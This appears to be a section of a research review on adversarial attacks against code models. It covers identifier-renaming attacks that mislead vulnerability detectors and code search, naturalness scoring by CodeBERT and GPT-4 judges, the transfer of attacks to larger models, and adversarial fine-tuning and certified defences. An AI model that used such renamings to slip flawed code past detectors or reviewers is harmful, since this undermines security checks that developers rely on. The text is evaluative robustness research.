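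Agreement also depends on which examples the raters see. A set that mixes `queue` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler` includes easy cases that raters can agree on, but the same people might disagree about most of ALERT's examples. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each attack as well as overall. Even a panel with high agreement may not be representative, because four students from one laboratory may share habits that other developers lack.

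### Similarity scores from CodeBERT

Many papers replace or supplement raters with an automatic score. Du and colleagues use CodeBERT to turn the original and the changed program into vectors u and v, then compute the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The average over all attacks is 0.9716 when the victim model is CodeBERT, 0.9715 for PLBART and 0.9701 for CodeGPT. Du and colleagues found CodeGPT's difference significant and took it as confirmation that CodeGPT is harder to attack. With thousands of programs, a test can detect a gap of 0.0015 even if no reader would notice it. A high value is also expected because most of a program stays the same when a few names change, so readers need to know how similar two unrelated functions would score for comparison.

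Besides scoring similarity, CodeBERT is one of the victim models in these experiments and a source of names. ALERT and BeamAttack select names by embedding similarity, and BeamAttack's candidates come from CodeBERT itself, so a CodeBERT similarity score partly measures how well an attack follows its own selection rule. When CodeBERT is the victim, a successful edit may work by moving the program's embedding, which would lower the score even if the new name looked fine to a person. An embedding model unrelated to both the attack and the victim would avoid both problems.

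Similarity scores and human ratings do not always rank attacks the same way. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, CODA had the lowest average similarity of all the attacks, 94.05% in clone detection and 93.40% in vulnerability detection, while ALERT had 96.45% and 97.67%. Yet Tian and colleagues' raters gave the two attacks about the same score. This is only weak evidence of a disagreement, because the two studies used different programs and Tian and colleagues were testing their own attack.

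*Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing seven automatic measures with human scores for adversarial examples. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings, was 0.46 for embedding similarity, −0.47 for edit distance, and only −0.19 for the share of identifiers changed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues use similar counts to argue that their attack, RNNS, produces normal-looking code. They report that it changes name length by 2.02 to 2.54 characters on average, against 3.39 to 6.82 for MHM. Such counts measure the size of an edit. Changing `buffer` to `bvffer` replaces one letter and keeps the length, but no developer would choose that name.

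Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable code is to a language model, had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.06). One reason may be that some programs are unpredictable even before they are edited. Le-Cong and colleagues allow for this by measuring the relative change in unpredictability from the original program to the edited one. Their metric reaches an AUC of 0.7, so it ranks a random natural edit above a random unnatural one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

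### GPT-4 as the judge

Mu and colleagues also asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to rate more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples from 1 to 5. ALERT's examples averaged 1.94, compared with 3.95 from Yang and colleagues' raters. Between 70% and 96% of ALERT's examples scored 1 or 2, depending on the victim model and task. BeamAttack averaged 2.33, WIR-Random 1.18 and MHM 1.16.

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4 is harsher than people, but Mu and colleagues' own human ratings do not support this. They had six computing professionals rate half of the examples. On ALERT's examples, these raters gave the same score as GPT-4 in 49% of cases and a score within one point in 90%. Suppose that every disagreement was in ALERT's favour and as large as the scale allows. The human average could then exceed GPT-4's by at most

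0.41 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 = 0.81 points

which would put it at about 2.75, if GPT-4's average was similar on the half that people rated. That is still 1.2 points below 3.95. Much of the gap is therefore between two groups of people working under different conditions.

Strictness alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the difference between a panel of four and a panel of six has a standard error of about 0.32, and the gap of 1.2 points is almost four times that. The choice of examples may explain more. Yang and colleagues used short C functions on which every attack could succeed, while Mu and colleagues used every successful attack on three Java datasets, including long programs. ALERT also builds names from fragments of words, which can produce non-words. In one of Mu and colleagues' examples of a renaming attack, `swapBlank` becomes `swapBlace`,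 and GPT-4 rates the edited program 2.

The prompt's wording may also lower scores, because Mu and colleagues tell GPT-4 which of the two programs is adversarial. It is unclear whether the human raters were told this too. Swapping the labels on some pairs would test the effect. If the original program's score falls when it is labelled adversarial, the label is influencing the judge. To separate the other causes, one panel could rate examples from both studies under both sets of instructions.

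Mu and colleagues cite Mann-Whitney tests with p < 0.05 as part of their evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people. This reverses the meaning of the test, because a small p-value is evidence that two sets of scores differ.

The rates of exact agreement are more useful, but they vary with the attack. GPT-4 matched the human raters on 86% of MHM's examples and 82% of WIR-Random's. It was least reliable on the attacks whose naturalness is in dispute, matching the raters on 57% of BeamAttack's examples and 49% of ALERT's. The high rates are partly due to easy cases. GPT-4 gave MHM's examples a score of 1 between 75% and 97% of the time, so a judge that always answered 1 would have matched GPT-4 just as often.

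Mu and colleagues trained a smaller model on GPT-4's ratings and used it to score 1,000 original programs from each dataset. More than 60% scored 4 or below, so even code that developers wrote often fails to get full marks. Only 4% to 9% scored 2 or below, which makes low scores for adversarial examples meaningful, though the originals were presumably not labelled "adversarial". None of the human panels described above appears to have rated original programs as a control.

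If researchers accept GPT-4's scores, filtering by naturalness completely changes the ranking of attacks. The table uses Mu and colleagues' results for CodeBERT in clone detection and counts only successes with a score of 3 or more.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Successes scoring 3 or more | Success rate after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 36.59% | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| WIR-Random | 28.70% | 0.89% | 0.26% |
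| BeamAttack | 17.52% | 14.12% | 2.47% |
| ALERT | 11.07% | 7.96% | 0.88% |

MHM falls from first place to last. As with invalid variants, the filtered rates are probably too low, because each search stopped at its first success. With a threshold of 2 instead of 3, BeamAttack's filtered rate would be 11.9%, nearly five times as high. Researchers should choose the threshold in advance when one point on a judge's scale changes the result this much.

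### Newer tests of model judges

More recent work measures agreement between models and people on related tasks. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to rate code review comments and compared its ratings with those of two of its authors on 100 comments. Kappa was 1 for civility, 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and only 0.64 for clarity, one of the more subjective qualities. The two authors had first settled their own disagreements by discussion, so the figures do not show whether the model disagreed with them more than they had disagreed with each other.

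*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) addresses this by grouping items by how much people agreed on them. It re-analyses model judges on 1,163 code summaries, on commit messages, and on 124 Java methods that nine computer science students had rated for readability. An overall figure can hide poor performance on contested items. Suppose people agree about 70 of 100 programs, and a judge matches them on 67 of those but on only 12 of the other 30. Its overall agreement is 79%, but it fails on most of the contested programs, where a second opinion would be useful.

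None of these results transfer directly to adversarial code. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may judge better. A leading prompt or an ambiguous question would still affect a better model, so researchers need to check each judge on a sample of the examples it will rate.

### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Whether a judge decides that code looks natural or that an attack succeeded, its mistakes affect the measured rate in a predictable way. Let a be the true rate, for instance the share of examples that really are natural. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of these that the judge accepts. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of the remaining examples that it wrongly accepts. Out of n examples, the judge accepts TPR × a × n correctly and FPR × (1 − a) × n by mistake. Dividing by n gives the expected measured rate:

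measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If no example is natural, a judge with an FPR of 30% will still report that about 30% are, however many it rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a comparison can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, an attack truly succeeds 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The table shows the error rates their figures imply, with counts for 100 outputs from each system.

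| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes accepted | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures wrongly accepted | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 38 + 42 = 80 | 45 + 35 = 80 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B appears 14 points more vulnerable than System A, although the two are equally vulnerable, because the judge is strict with A's outputs and lenient with B's. The judge's overall accuracy does not show this difference.

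Such differences occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own outputs. In code attacks, this preference could help Strike if the judge were related to the language model that writes Strike's structural edits.

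If researchers know the two error rates for an attack, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a separate sample for each attack or system. With 50 real successes and 50 failures labelled for system B, uncertainty in the error rates alone would give the corrected rate a margin of about ±13 points, so a small sample can reveal a serious bias, but not correct it precisely. The correction also treats the human labels as the truth, so for naturalness, where developers often disagree, it can only estimate what that particular panel would have said.

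## How far the results carry

Once researchers have corrected every error described so far, including the judge's, their success rate is accurate for one victim model, one task and one set of attack settings. How well it predicts the attack's success against another system depends on how closely that system resembles the one they tested.

### A small family of victim models

Yang, Du, Tian, Zhang, Duan and their colleagues all attack CodeBERT in their papers. The other victim models are mostly GraphCodeBERT, CodeGPT, PLBART and CodeT5, fine-tuned on a few datasets of single functions such as Devign, BigCloneBench and CodeSearchNet. These models resemble each other. Risse and Böhme chose six top vulnerability detectors with public code, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and PLBART, and all six were transformers with the same basic architecture. Results on five similar models are weaker evidence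 about code models in general than results on five unrelated models would be.

Duan and colleagues published the Strike attack in September 2026, and the two "recent" models in their paper are StarCoderBase-1B, from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from 2024. They tested both models only on vulnerability detection and compared Strike with a single baseline attack, CODA. On the Qwen model, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of programs and CODA on 96.18%. But the Qwen model was only 61.86% accurate before the attack, slightly below CodeBERT's 63.76%, so the test doesn't show how Strike performs against a better detector than CodeBERT.

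The mix of programs is also unusual. About 46% of Devign's functions are labeled vulnerable, and Risse and Böhme note that the share in real repositories is much smaller. If 1% of functions were vulnerable, a pooled success rate would almost entirely measure false alarms on harmless code rather than vulnerabilities hidden from the model.

### Tests on larger and hosted models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use larger models. Wu and colleagues ran two for their December 2025 survey, on code translation and vulnerability detection. Wang and colleagues attacked code search in August 2026. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026), Paul, Zhu and Bayley studied how small changes to a task description affect the code a model writes. They revised the paper in November 2026, but the models they used date from 2021 to 2023.

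| Experiment | Larger models | What changes | Source of the edits | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, translation | GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B | The program to translate | Fixed benchmark | Fall in correct translations, or in BLEU |
| Wu and colleagues, vulnerability detection | The same six | The function to classify | Fixed rules | Change in accuracy |
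| Wang and colleagues, code search | GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-Pro | Wrong answers among the candidates | Search on CodeT5+ | Fall in retrieval accuracy |
| Paul and colleagues, code generation | Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B, Falcon | The task description | Closest paraphrase first | Distance to the first failure |

None of these measures is the attack success rate of the older papers. The translation experiment comes closest. Wu and colleagues took 200 programs from CoTR, a benchmark for translation between Java and Python, and compared the share translated correctly before and after edits such as exchanging one kind of loop for another. The robustness drop is

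drop = 1 − (share correct after the edit) / (share correct before)

For GPT-4o translating Java into Python, the relative drop is 1 − 0.839/0.891 = 5.8%, or about ten programs. This drop equals the success rate of an attack with one fixed edit if the share after the edit counts only programs that the model also translated correctly before it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 lost 7.8% each. The three models that reason before answering lost more, with 11.8% for o3, 13.1% for Qwen3 and 13.3% for Gemini. Some of o3's losses may be due to chance, because its temperature cannot be set to 0.

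In the other direction, from Python to Java, Qwen3's drop was 38.3%. Wu and colleagues traced this to answers that broke the test framework's formatting rules, for instance by not declaring the method static. A reader could easily mistake such a drop for a failure to understand the edited program.

They conclude that, on CoTR, large models are more robust than CodeT5, GraphCodeBERT, PLBART and UniXcoder. The figures for these four older models come from the original papers, so the two groups of models did not translate the same sample of programs.

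The other translation benchmark, from Java to C#, gives a less clear result. It scores translations by BLEU, and some of its edits rebuild the program's text by walking through its syntax tree in breadth-first order. After such an edit, the older models' average score fell from 78.96 to 13.34, a relative drop of 83%. The six large models' average fell from 23.84 to 9.97, a relative drop of 58%. The large models look more robust by this measure, but their scores after the edit are lower. Their scores also started lower because they had not been trained to imitate this dataset's reference translations. Another edit deletes part of the syntax tree, so a faithful translation of the remaining code should differ from the reference.

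In vulnerability detection, most of the larger models lost more accuracy under attack than a small model did. Wu and colleagues used edits that plant misleading clues, such as giving a function a name that sounds safe or adding a harmless call to a function with a bad reputation. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1% for UniXcoder, the small model, which was fine-tuned on BigVul. It fell by 4.4% for GPT-4o and by 13.2% to 19.1% for the other five large models.

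UniXcoder had an advantage here because, unlike the large models, it was trained on examples from BigVul. Its F1 score on unedited code was about 0.85, while the large models scored 0.61 to 0.66. It may have learned patterns in the dataset that misleading names don't change. The ranking also averages gains and losses, which can cancel. Across four of the edits, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.3% on C but rose by 6.7% on C++, so its small average change doesn't mean its answers were stable.

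### Renamings that transfer

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that an attack on a small model can mislead a much larger one. They use CodeT5+ to rename identifiers in an irrelevant piece of code so that a search engine ranks it above the right answer.

The renaming attack was tested on two language models as well as on search engines. The test used RepoQA, in which a model reads a description and picks the matching function from a set of candidates. Two wrong candidates were replaced with renamed versions. Averaged over Python, C++, Java, Rust and TypeScript, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.0% and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 95.0% to 78.0%. Both models lost at least 14 percentage points in every language. This is good evidence that misleading names still influence much larger models, and in more than one language.

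The kind of name matters, however. The attack normally requires new names to match the style of the original identifier, for example by having at least as many underscores or capital letters. Without this rule, the attack worked about as well on CodeT5+, but GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy recovered to 90.4% and Gemini's to 91.4%. In Du and colleagues' experiments on small models, by contrast, MHM's random names succeeded far more often than ALERT's natural ones. Larger models may be better at ignoring names that look out of place. The tasks differ too much to establish this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the strongest attack on CodeBERT will also be strongest on a newer model.

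The measured damage to search engines depends heavily on the number of decoys. Wang and colleagues report the mean reciprocal rank, which scores each query 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, then averages the scores. When they turned a tenth of the wrong candidates into decoys for each query, the average fell from 87.06 to 9.52 (out of 100) for Voyage-code-3, a commercial model. They then built a more realistic corpus of 500 snippets shared by 20 queries, with one decoy per query. The average for Nomic-embed-code, a large open model, fell from 81.2 to 66.8, but the right answer was in the top five as often as before. A single decoy can push a right answer from first place to second, which halves the query's score, but a developer who looks at five results will still see it. They did not test Voyage-code-3 on the shared corpus, and 20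 queries give only a rough estimate.

### Small changes to the request

Paul and colleagues changed the English descriptions of 900 Java tasks and included no code in the input. For each task, they replaced words with close neighbours in a word embedding and sorted the paraphrases by similarity to the original. They tried the paraphrases in that order until the model wrote a program that behaved differently from the one it had written for the original description. This took two to three replaced words on average and fewer than 17 queries per task.

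Their measure is the distance to the first failure, so it can't be converted directly to a success rate. The paraphrases also don't always preserve the meaning. One of their examples is a request for a program to "replace a specified protagonist while another character", but the original request was to replace one character in a text with another. A model that writes a different program for the paraphrased request has not necessarily made a mistake.

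The choice of similarity measure also affects the ranking. With a measure based on the language model RoBERTa, Gemini Pro 1.0 was significantly more robust than each of the other three models. With the other measures, most of these differences were not significant. Models failed sooner on more complex tasks with every measure.

### Did the older findings hold?

The finding that harmless-looking edits can mislead code models has held up on newer systems. Renaming fooled GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro in code search, and Štorek and colleagues' search-based attack made Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and GPT-4.1 fail most of the HumanEval+ problems they could otherwise solve. *NameTrap* extends the finding to coding agents, but there an attack succeeds when the agent introduces a vulnerability rather than when a model gives a wrong label.

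The size of the effect is much harder to compare, because the newer tests often use fixed edits while the older ones search for the worst edit. The two methods give very different results even on the same model. When Risse and Böhme renamed functions or their parameters in Devign without any search, CodeBERT's accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ALERT, which searches for damaging names, succeeded on 53.62% of the Devign functions it attacked. GPT-4o's 5.8% drop in translation therefore belongs with the fixed-edit results, and the gap between it and ALERT's 53.62% is not evidence that models have become ten times more robust.

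GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro are the newest models in the four experiments above, and stronger models have since replaced them. The results for these two are a reason to test current models for the same weakness, but not a substitute for measuring its rate in those models.

### The case for narrow benchmarks

Small, old models are useful test subjects because researchers can keep their weights fixed, retrain them with several seeds and inspect their gradients. None of this is possible with a hosted model that may change during the experiment. Testing the same models in different papers also makes errors visible. The unexplained halving of ALERT's success rate between two papers was noticed only because both groups had attacked CodeBERT on the same clone detection data.

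Running time may also limit how far the results carry. ALERT made about 2,700 queries per program in one of Du and colleagues' tests, and Paul and colleagues report about 18 seconds per query for their larger models. At that speed, attacking one program would take about 13.5 hours if the queries ran one after another.

Small models can also help predict which attacks will work on large ones. For 10,000 pairs of queries and Python snippets, Wang and colleagues compared how much each renaming raised the similarity score on a small model and on Voyage-code-3. The correlation was 0.64 when they computed the names on CodeT5+ and 0.88 with OASIS, another open model. This supports using small models to find promising attacks, but it does not show that attacks or defences will rank the same way on large models as on small ones.

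A reasonable compromise is to keep the old benchmark for comparison and add a test on a current model, using a few hundred programs and a limited number of queries. If the attacks rank the same way on both, there is some reason to trust the old benchmark. Otherwise, the paper's claims should cover only the small models.

### What fine-tuning on adversarial examples achieves

Many attack papers also propose defending the victim model by adding the attack's adversarial examples to its training data and fine-tuning it again. Yang and colleagues report that this raised accuracy on ALERT-generated examples by 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT. The models evidently learned to handle ALERT's kind of renaming, but testing on stored examples exaggerates such gains.

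An attack succeeds only when the model gets the altered program wrong, so the model's accuracy on successful attacks starts at 0%. On a task with two labels, random guessing would score 50% on the same programs. Even retraining on the original data with a new seed would raise the score, since many of CodeBERT's predictions on Devign functions change with the seed. That retrained model is the right control for the defence, because it shows how much of the gain has nothing to do with adversarial examples.

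Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three vulnerability detectors on ALERT's examples and tested them on stored examples from Strike. The detectors averaged 50.84% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, compared with 68.62% after fine-tuning on Strike's own examples.

Wang and colleagues attacked the defended model itself. Before the defence, their renamings raised the similarity between a query and an irrelevant snippet by 39.90 points on CodeT5+. After they fine-tuned the model with a mixture of ordinary and robustness training, the same renamings raised it by only 4.00 points. But new renamings computed on the fine-tuned model raised it by 34.70 points, so most of the weakness remained. Training for robustness alone limited the increase from new renamings to 7.14 points, but it also reduced the share of queries with the right snippet in the top five from 88.0% to 42.6%.

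### Do the gains carry over to other edits?

Yang and colleagues also used MHM to attack models fine-tuned on ALERT's examples. Risse and Böhme point out that both attacks rename identifiers, so the test covers only a closely related kind of edit. They designed a broader test with 11 transformations, including renaming and reordering parameters, inserting comments and adding code that never runs.

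For each transformation, they trained a model on code edited that way, then tested it on code with the same edit and on code with each of the other edits. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for six models compared with ordinary training and unedited test code.

| Training code | Test code | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Edited | −2.5 | −4.3 |
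| Edited | Same edit | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Edited | Different edit | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same edit restored an average of 69.0% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66.2% of the lost F1 score on VulDeePecker, another vulnerability dataset. Training on a different edit made the loss larger on average, by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

The last two percentages make the changes look larger than they do in the table because Risse and Böhme averaged the models' relative changes. A model that had lost little to begin with can dominate such an average. CoTexT, for example, lost 0.6 points on VulDeePecker after ordinary training and 2.0 points after training on a different edit, so its loss more than tripled. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better on that dataset after training on a different edit, but all six models did worse on Devign.

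Some of the extra loss may come from training on edited code of any kind. Testing the same models on unedited programs would show how much. Either way, the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that protection from one kind of edit extends to another. It is weaker evidence about attacks that search for their edits, because the edits here were fixed.

When Risse and Böhme trained models on a random mixture of edits and tested them on an edit they had left out, the models recovered part of the lost accuracy. This may be because the mixture often contained an edit similar to the missing one, such as another way of inserting comments.

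A defence can also make a model ignore edits that matter. Risse and Böhme tested the six models on vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions. After ordinary training on Devign, the models' accuracy ranged from 29.4% to 52.7%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that gives the same answer before and after a patch may do well against renaming attacks, but it is useless for checking whether a fix worked. Defence papers should therefore test edits that should change the answer as well as edits that should not.

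### Certified bounds

An attack can only find failures, whereas a certificate proves that none exist within a stated limit. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, describe what they believe is the first certification method for code models. It makes many copies of a program, randomly changes characters in 90% of the identifiers in each copy, and has the model classify each one. The most common answer becomes the prediction. The certified radius is the number of identifiers an attacker can rename without being able to change that prediction.

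A simplified version shows why voting can give a guarantee. Suppose a program has ten identifiers, and each copy keeps one of them at random and hides the other nine completely. An attacker who renames r identifiers can affect only the copies that keep one of those r, which is a share of r/10. If 80% of the copies vote for the right label, at least

80% − 10% × r

still do so after the attack. With two labels, the right one wins as long as this is above 50%, so the certified radius is 2. The method of Han and colleagues alters names without hiding them, which leaves traces of the attacker's choice in every copy, so their proof has to cover a more complicated case.

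The reported average radius of 1.63 identifiers does not guarantee that the model withstands one renaming in every program, because some programs may have a radius of 0 and others a larger one. Readers need the share of programs that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least 1, at least 2 and so on.

The guarantee covers only consistent renaming. It does not cover an attacker who rewrites a loop or renames more identifiers than the radius allows. It also applies to the vote and not to the underlying model, so the user has to run many predictions per program. Such methods usually estimate the vote shares from a random sample of copies, and the certificate then holds with a chosen high probability.

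Han and colleagues also report that voting lowered the average attack success rate in defect detection from 42.43% to 9.74%, while accuracy fell by only 0.29%. This result is empirical, so unlike a valid certificate, it might not hold against a stronger attack.

### Four conclusions from one success rate

| Conclusion | Support from a typical study | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails on some harmless edits | Strong | Proof that at least one counted example preserves behaviour |
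| Attack A beats attack B in this setup | Conditional | Equal budgets and tuning, and a paired test |
| Model A is safer than model B | Weak | Several strong attacks, retrained copies and more than one task |
| Real attackers will succeed | None without a threat model | A test of the deployed system under realistic limits |

One verified example shows that a model can fail but gives almost no information about how often it fails. Strike may well beat CODA on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B but not on another model.

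Claims about which model is safer are weaker still, because the ranking can change with the attack and the task. Wu and colleagues tested the same six large models on vulnerability detection and on translation from Java to Python. GPT-4o lost least and Gemini lost most on both tasks, which suggests some differences carry over. But Llama 4 tied for second in translation and came fifth in vulnerability detection. The rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.5, which could easily be chance with six models.

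Predicting what real attackers can do requires a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can try. Duan and colleagues describe their setting as offline testing. Strike uses the victim model's confidence scores, which a deployed scanner may not reveal. For summarization, it also needs the developer's reference summary, which an outsider attacking unfamiliar code would not have. Someone hiding a flaw in their own function knows the right label, but they may not need an attack at all, because the CodeBERT detector that Risse and Böhme trained missed 42.8% of the unedited Devign functions labelled vulnerable.

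A deployed system usually has defences besides the detector. Suppose an attack fools the detector 90% of the time, a reviewer misses the flaw 50% of the time and a second scanner misses it 40% of the time. If these events are independent, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%. An attacker who can submit ten unrelated changes and needs only one to get through succeeds with probability 1 − 0.82^10 = 86%. A measured success rate of 90% is compatible with both figures, so a claim about real attackers has to state how many attempts they get and which other defences they face.
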